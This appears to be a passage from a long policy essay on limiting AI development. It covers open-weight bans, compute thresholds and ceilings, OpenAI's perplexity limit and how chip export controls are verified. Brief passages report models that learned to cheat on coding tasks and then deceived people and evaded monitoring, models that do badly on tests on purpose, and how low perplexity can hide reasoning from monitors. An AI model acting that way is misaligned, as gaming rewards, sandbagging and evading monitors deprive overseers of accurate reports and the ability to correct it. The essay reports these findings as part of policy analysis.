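Alexander replies that privacy is already poor. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada, so the company was evidently reading some conversations. Plan A would at least require companies to offer consumers some AI that keeps no records. But a government with access to nearly all chats is more dangerous than a company that reads some of them, and no other government would have much reason to enforce the privacy rule. One commenter on the critique applied the same argument to the whole plan, saying that any government able to carry out Plan A could carry out a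 version without the privacy protections.

The Plan A author who replied to the critique said this was just as true of the alternatives. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private computing. If so, governments should probably drop the ban and allow a larger private share, since these two restrictions are the parts of the plan that frighten people most.

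### The end of new open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can withdraw it and no government can read what they ask it. Plan A would leave existing copies alone but stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030.

Alexander defends the ban on open-weight models partly by arguing that few may be released anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train. If a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give one away. Governments may also act first for security reasons, because anyone with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards. Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's restricted models Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months of his writing.

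Instead of open weights, Plan A relies on a duty to publish research, which would let any company with enough computing power build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, that each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. People whose government censored AI could then use a foreign model.

Alexander is less optimistic than his colleagues about this. A government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish. It could also tell foreign companies to block its citizens, and he says they always comply when the United States demands this. People with technical skills could get round the block, but they are also the main users of open-weight models.

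Even if limits on hardware entrenched a few large firms, ten companies would still be better than one. Plan A predicts that without limits, a single company, or a government that controls it, could end up with most of the world's economic power. A registry alone would do nothing to prevent that and might make it worse, since a large company can afford inspections and secure buildings more easily than a small one. Publishing research and giving smaller countries a share of the chips would help prevent it, but a self-interested government would be most tempted to leave out these measures.

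### MIRI's answer on state power

MIRI's proposed ban would leave governments less to control, because no one would build new frontier models. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an answer on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology and have used it on chemical weapons. It also argues that banning one more technology would make little difference to the balance of power between state and citizen, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. The ban would bind governments too, so no state would get its own superintelligence.

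MIRI also argues that a ban would be least intrusive now. If people can do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, a government would have to monitor everyone's laptop to stop them.

This is a good answer to the fear of totalitarianism, but it makes the ban sound milder than it is in MIRI's own draft. The draft's ban on research would mean telling thousands of scientists what they may not study or publish. Arms control has some precedents for this, such as the secrecy of nuclear weapons designs. But governments have rarely restricted a field that employs so many people and has so many harmless uses.

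### The cost of waiting

Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, also makes a strong case for speeding it up. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a limit on chips delays such cures, people will die who would otherwise have lived.

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to at most about 60 million more deaths. The true number would be much lower, because AI can't prevent every death and new treatments still need trials, factories and clinics. For people alive today, a one-year delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points. Plan A's ten-year delay would have to lower that chance by about 7 points.

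Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends almost entirely on how dangerous AI is. Lifland and colleagues use a risk of 75% at full speed and about 15% under Plan A, as does Kokotajlo, and on those figures even a ten-year delay is well worth it. For someone who puts the whole risk at 1%, a one-year delay would have to remove most of that risk to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay could never be worthwhile.

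Counting future generations makes the case for caution much stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delaying technology loses an enormous amount of value, because a more advanced civilisation could support far more people. But he concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because those people will benefit only if the technology arrives in their lifetimes.

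A delay only helps if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Opponents of a proposed limit can therefore fairly ask the government to explain what would happen during the delay.

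Some limits would cost much more than others. Alexander guesses that Plan A's chip regulations would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of computing falls by 30% a year. A 5% rise would cancel about seven weeks of that fall. But his guess covers only paperwork and inspections. It leaves out the permits that would limit how many chips companies could add, which could cost far more. Larsen and Dean's cap on research would shift computing to customers in the short run, so a hospital or drug company would get more use of today's models while it waited for better ones.

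Defence is the hardest benefit to give up. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A limit that slowed the development of these defences would leave defenders exposed to anyone who ignored it. Armies make a similar case for autonomous weapons. A government could reduce the problem by giving defenders early access to new models, but it would again be deciding who gets the best AI.

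### Public opinion

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, less than two weeks after the argument over Amodei's essay. It found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The overall margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

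In the same survey, about eight in ten people said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Trump's main argument against a slowdown therefore seems to matter less to most Americans than the concerns of people who want one.

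That doesn't mean they would support a limit on chips or robots. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast because they fear job losses may want retraining or unemployment pay rather than a limit on hardware. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving trucks, which a ceiling on training compute might not delay. People also rated each priority separately, so the results don't show how many would accept a slowdown if it meant falling behind China.

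Americans also have little confidence in the politicians who would run such a system. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

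## Whether computing power tracks danger

People who want to regulate training by FLOP count, with either a threshold or a ceiling, assume that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. Some critics accept that AI could be dangerous but reject this assumption. If they are right, a ceiling does more damage than a threshold because it bans harmless models outright.

### More compute, more capability

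When a language model predicts the next token of a text, it gives every possible token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. Researchers average this over text the model has never seen. Scaling laws relate the average to training compute:

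loss = floor + A × compute^(−b)

The loss has a floor because no model could predict every word. Researchers estimate A and b from small training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the gap between a model's loss and the floor. The gain is small but regular, and companies use this pattern to forecast how good a large model will be before they pay to train it.

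OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pre-training still makes models better. But OpenAI published them after the models' abilities were known. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

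If two developers use the same methods and data, the one with more compute will very probably get the more capable model. This may not hold when their methods differ.

### Better algorithms and data

MIRI set its ceiling using a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, a figure from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small experiment to find out where the gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of these and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP per run, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so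 together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

That is well below threefold, but it may be a poor guide to large models. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less at that scale. They also point out that many better recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which a test on tiny models can't detect.

A much larger figure, 13-fold a year, is the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score, reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average fall at 47% a quarter.

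This is the price of using a model, which can fall while training compute rises. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would be most efficient for their size, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. The price also matters for danger, since a lower price lets more people run more copies. But using 13 instead of 3 in a calculation about training thresholds would give the wrong answer.

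### What happens to a fixed number

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year. After t years it takes 10^26 ÷ 3^t FLOP, which is 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. The table shows how long the requirement takes to fall to two well-known limits at different rates of decline. The tenfold rate only illustrates a much faster trend.

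| Annual fall in compute needed | Reaches 10^25 (EU threshold) | Reaches 10^24 (MIRI's ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

A law might require developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If a model just above this threshold could help an amateur make a biological weapon, then in a little over four years, at the threefold rate, someone could train an equally capable model for around a million dollars without having to report it. The threshold would still cover the leading companies, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would by then achieve what takes about 8 × 10^27 today, and the most capable models would probably remain above it. A fixed threshold is therefore tolerable if the main fear is losing control of the newest models, but much worse if the fear is misuse of abilities that are no longer new.

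A fixed ceiling buys time:

delay in years = log(compute needed today ÷ ceiling) ÷ log(annual fall)

If a superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a ceiling of 10^24 would delay it by 8.4 years at the threefold rate. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 would delay it by 2.1 years.

A ceiling might also slow the research that weakens it, because nobody could test new methods on large models. Improvements that only make huge runs possible would be useless under a low ceiling. But Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data in runs of 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount at which MIRI would start monitoring. One H100 can complete such a run in about seven hours. A ceiling alone would not affect this kind of research, so supporters of a ceiling need either to adopt MIRI's ban on research or to keep lowering the ceiling.

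### Thinking time

A count of the computing used to train a model leaves out the computing it does when somebody uses it. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and tend to do better if they write for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares training to improving a person's intuition, and this extra computation to letting the person think methodically.

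OpenAI's original chart for o1 plotted the model's accuracy in a mathematics competition against the computation it used when answering, on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily on that scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation again. Longer thinking can therefore make up for a smaller training run, but the computation needed grows quickly.

Users can also combine models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers had six openly available models build on one another's answers. The combination beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, on one benchmark, although each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It is unclear how a training-compute threshold would apply to such a system.

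MIRI considers the effect of computing power used to run a model much less well understood than the effect of computing power used in pre-training, and there is no accepted rate at which one substitutes for the other. Whoever has the most chips can gain the most capability when running a model, so a quota on chips would limit this gain, while a training threshold would not.

### Reinforcement learning

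After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning. They have a model attempt tasks such as writing code, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

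Newer evidence suggests the effect has grown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

Anthropic scored several OpenAI models on its own version of this index. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) lists the scores beside the models' losses in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

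| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, and its pre-training was clearly better. It still scored 12 points below o3, so a regulator who ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 by pre-training alone would have worried more about the lower-scoring model. Some of o3's advantage must come from thinking time, but these figures don't separate that from the effect of reinforcement learning.

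The EU counts compute used after pre-training towards its threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would, so developers can't stay below it by shifting compute to later stages. But both count every FLOP equally. If a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning adds more capability than one spent on pre-training, the total will still understate how capable newer models are.

### Small models that learn from large ones

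A distilled model can be nearly as capable as the larger model it learned from. Harned describes how a company could use this to get round the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company would train a large model above the threshold and never offer it in Europe, then sell a distilled model there that was trained with less. The Commission could still designate the distilled model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

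There is no good public estimate of how much computing power distillation saves. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models close to the leading ones in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The figure for gpt-oss-120B is a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4 and half the EU threshold. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation may all have helped such models perform well with less compute, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

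Distillation is less of a problem for oversight than the other three, because somebody has to build the teacher model first. A regulator who examines the teacher learns roughly what its students will be able to do, and has some time to prepare. Existing large models are the difficulty for a ceiling, because MIRI's draft would let people keep using them, and they could serve as teachers for new models below it.

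### Two critiques, and the reply to them

In 2024, when Biden's executive order was still in force, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied the same year that she had identified real difficulties but misjudged the purpose of thresholds.

Hooker has done better on the technical question than her critics, who advised regulators not to count the computing power used in later training. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning.

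Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue in *Beyond FLOPs* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, online digest) that any FLOP threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, that means less than a sixth of the compute.

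They also expect side effects. Developers might abandon compute-heavy designs just to avoid regulation, or stop training at the threshold and release a model that makes more mistakes. This seems unlikely if crossing the threshold only means filing reports, since a company that has spent a hundred million dollars on a model has little reason to make it worse to save on legal fees. A ceiling on compute, however, would give every developer a strong reason to get more out of each FLOP, which would speed up the efficiency gains that undermine the ceiling.

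Defenders of thresholds accept most of this, but they see a threshold as a first filter. It can flag some harmless models, because the tests that follow will clear them. Regulators can also set several thresholds and revise them. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary, and California's technology department must review the state's definition by 1 January 2027.

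Legislators have so far kept the main American threshold unchanged. Biden's order set it at 10^26 operations in October 2023, and the FRONTIER Act used the same figure in July 2026. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold a year in between, a run of that size would now achieve what took about 2 × 10^27 operations when the order appeared. Lowering the threshold has a drawback too, because at 10^24 it would cover anyone with a million dollars to spend on training.

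The reply works for thresholds, provided somebody revises them. It is a weaker defence of a ceiling because, although a ceiling can also change, no later test can clear a harmless model that exceeds it, and a dangerous model below it is legal.

### Other measures

Heim and Koessler discuss one alternative, effective compute, which adjusts a run's FLOP for the efficiency of its methods. A run of 10^25 FLOP would count as 10^26 if its methods were ten times as efficient as those of some base year. This would correct for better algorithms if regulators knew how efficient the methods were, but developers keep their best methods secret.

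| Measure | When a regulator can have it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods, thinking time |
| Effective compute | Before training, if the developer reveals its methods | Thinking time |
| Spending on training | Before training | Better methods, cheaper chips, thinking time |
| Company size | At any time | New laboratories with little revenue |
| Pre-training loss | During training | Reinforcement learning, thinking time |
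| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |

A threshold set in dollars goes out of date even faster than one set in FLOP. If computing gets 30% cheaper and methods improve threefold each year, a dollar buys about 4.3 times as much capability every year. Over four years, that grows to about 340 times as much, compared with 81 times for a fixed amount of compute. A threshold based on company size avoids this problem, but a company's size is weak evidence of whether any of its models is dangerous.

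Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. METR measures how long a task a model can complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, and that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose. Compute therefore still makes sense as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed.

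Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes monitoring the development process as well, by tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. The first is probably a better warning of an intelligence explosion than the size of any training run.

### OpenAI's perplexity limit

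In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on loss, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) expresses as perplexity, or e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step.

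A perplexity limit would not loosen as algorithms and data improve. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a FLOP ceiling will allow training that would previously have needed three times as much compute, while a perplexity limit will still allow only the same loss. For this reason, a METR researcher who was speaking personally, and whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute". Developers can also track the loss during a run and stop when it reaches the limit.

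Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because they split text into tokens differently. He also acknowledged that it doesn't measure progress outside pre-training or correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same text (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

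They worry more that developers could cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this at once, but might miss a subtler version.

Perplexity can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models choose between two answers. One is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident, so its average loss is 0.47. The other is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident, so its average loss is 0.42. The less accurate model has the lower loss, and therefore the lower perplexity, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

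Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out reinforcement learning and companies could game it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's worry that if companies can't improve pre-training, they will try to get more out of reinforcement learning, and can use the waiting time to find better training methods.

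The first of these incentives could make AI more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, and cheating may raise its score. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A perplexity limit might push developers towards the kind of training most likely to produce this behaviour.

On the other hand, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues, with evidence from several sources, that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Overseers currently catch some bad behaviour by reading that reasoning, so a limit on how low perplexity can go would help to keep it informative. It is unknown whether this benefit outweighs the harm from extra reinforcement learning.

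Larsen and colleagues would adopt the limit anyway, as a first standard that companies could improve. But they think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit alone would come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion. It would have to be combined with at least a limit on what the finished model can do, and ideally with some restraint on the discovery of better pre-training methods.

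### Data that would settle the dispute

AI companies already have much of the missing evidence. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Compute still tracks pre-training progress well if much larger training runs caused the change, but a FLOP count misses most of that progress if better methods caused it.

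gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspects in *gw's Shortform* that the drop came from both scale and accumulated research. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research from those years to several larger runs in quick succession. Knowing the training compute of each of the 13 models would show how much of the drop came from scale. The test text could also explain part of the drop, since it was a small sample from OpenAI's own code. Testing on a second sample from elsewhere would help to rule that out.

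A company could measure the effect of reinforcement learning by giving copies of one pre-trained model different amounts of it and testing them all with the same thinking time. It could then vary each copy's thinking time to measure that effect separately. To measure the effect of distillation, it could train a small model to the same score with and without a teacher model's answers and compare the compute used. A regulator could use these results to give each kind of compute its own weight instead of counting them equally.

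Showing how capability relates to harm would take separate studies, namely trials in which people attempt safe versions of dangerous tasks with help from models of different sizes, and tests of how often more capable models deceive their overseers. If danger rises smoothly with capability, a numerical limit makes sense even if nobody knows exactly where to set it. If danger depends mostly on how a developer trained the model, regulators should put more effort into examining the training.

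Companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish it, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

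## Whether limits can be verified and enforced

A company that won't publish data about its AI training will be even less willing to show it to inspectors from a rival country. An international limit therefore has to depend on things inspectors can count or measure for themselves. They can do this fairly well for large numbers of AI chips, less well for robots, and hardly at all for the software that makes a drone autonomous.

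### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip changes hands several times. TSMC might make it for Nvidia, which sells it to a server maker, and it may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data centre. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, according to Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The table shows what a government could check along the way.

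| Step | Possible check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Shared register of every chip and every later transfer | Proposal; companies keep only their own records |
| Export | Licence, laboratory test, limit on numbers | In force in the United States for some chips and destinations |
| Shipping | Tracking devices hidden in the goods | US authorities have used them on some shipments |
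| Customer | Identity checks, list of remote users | A condition of some US licences |
| Location | Visits, or timed signals from the chip | Some visits; Nvidia plans to require tracking software abroad; US bill pending |
| Data centre | Measuring power use | Practical for large sites |
| Use | Telling training apart from inference | Simple inspections are possible; automatic methods are research |
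| Restriction | Chips that need permission to run | Research |

A government could introduce some of these checks in about a year, according to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

The best place to start counting advanced chips is the factory, because few factories make them. The University of Cambridge's announcement of a paper by Sastry and colleagues describes an audited international register, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Each chip could have its own identifier. Auditors could compare the register with the number of silicon wafers the factory had processed. The two would match only approximately, because some chips on every wafer are faulty, and a government with its own factories might use the discrepancy to hide chips. The researchers also warned of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

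Chip companies have sometimes tracked chips by hand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This is expensive, and nobody could do it for millions of chips.

A register would also miss every chip that left the factory before the register began. Under MIRI's draft agreement, police and intelligence agencies would search for these chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits one country can demand to make in another).

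### What the United States already requires

American export rules already include a kind of compute quota, although it is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI rather than to prevent a catastrophe. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 15 January. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China, but it now considers applications case by case for the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and less powerful chips.

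To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about a third higher than an H100. The main conditions are:

- China's total of a given chip, measured by processing performance, may not exceed half of what American customers have received since it went on sale. If they have received a million, China may have 500,000.
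- The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
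- The chips may not serve military purposes. A buyer that rents them out may not pass the weights of models trained on them to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory test is the most reliable of these checks, but it takes place before the chips are exported. After that, BIS depends largely on what the buyer has told the exporter. The rule lets BIS confirm the exporter's statements by any method it thinks appropriate, but doesn't provide for inspectors in Chinese data centres. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, so the conditions may never be tested for long.

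On 31 May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if that company is outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let some of these companies buy chips without a licence, though Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

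A company can also rent chips in another country. Since 19 November, an American rule has required exporters to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

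Chinese regulators control AI at the level of models, which must be registered and tested, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This gives China some of the staff and experience it would need to enforce a limit at home, but it gives the United States no assurance that China would comply with one.

### Finding a chip after the sale

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate that Tavenner cites. If these were all H100s in one data centre, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days. The real number could be much higher or lower, because researchers have to estimate it from schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smuggling happens.

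BIS looks for smugglers using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that BIS has very limited resources for this. American authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

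Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five ways of locating a chip after export: visiting it, having the owner send it in by post, inspecting it by video, using inventory software, and geolocating it. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and one form of geolocation, called ping-based verification, met all four requirements.

A trusted server can check how far away a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify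 the country but not the building.

The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers would still use visits to follow up on suspicious results.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. It is not yet law, but on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip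 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill has weaknesses even if the technology works. Inventory software would satisfy it, although CSET found such tools insecure. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips back beforehand, so visits need to be random or at very short notice. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

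Nvidia has started to act against chip smuggling without waiting for Congress. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date. Voltgrid News puts the tool's coverage at 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China.

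Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and the record of export controls supports this. That record is a less useful guide to a treaty, because the Chinese government has little reason to block chips it wants its companies to have, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to help find smuggled chips. The smuggling that has occurred under export controls shows what to expect if one government signs a treaty and then helps its companies cheat.

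### What the chips are doing

A chip's location is weak evidence of its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also says live tracking isn't feasible at scale. Nvidia's private remarks to Foster make that claim less convincing, but the point about Singapore is right. It matters even more for a compute ceiling than for export controls.

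Power use helps to find large sites. A secret data centre with 150,000 H100s would draw nearly 190 megawatts before cooling, at about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. The 16 chips that MIRI would let anyone keep unregistered would draw only 20 kilowatts, about as much as three home car chargers. Training spread over many small sites is a known weakness of any system designed to find large ones.

Inspectors at a registered data centre would first have to find out whether it was training a new model or only running existing ones. MIRI's draft depends on this, and so would the pause at the start of Plan A. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 expects that pause to use "something like inference-only verification". The data centre could record the questions it sends to an approved model and the model's answers. Inspectors would then pick some of the questions at random, rerun them on the same model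 and compare the results. If the recorded work accounts for all the chips' time, none is left for training. Researchers still have to make this reliable against a government that is trying to cheat, and find a way to stop inspectors from reading people's conversations.

A high limit is much easier to verify than a low one because the accounting can be less accurate. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, they would miss the equivalent of 1,000 chips, which perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. Those chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days but would need about 79 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27.

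Simpler methods are available now. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could work beside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware, as they do at nuclear power plants and banks. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That seems right for a big run in a data centre that inspectors know about, but on-site inspection doesn't help with data centres they don't know about.

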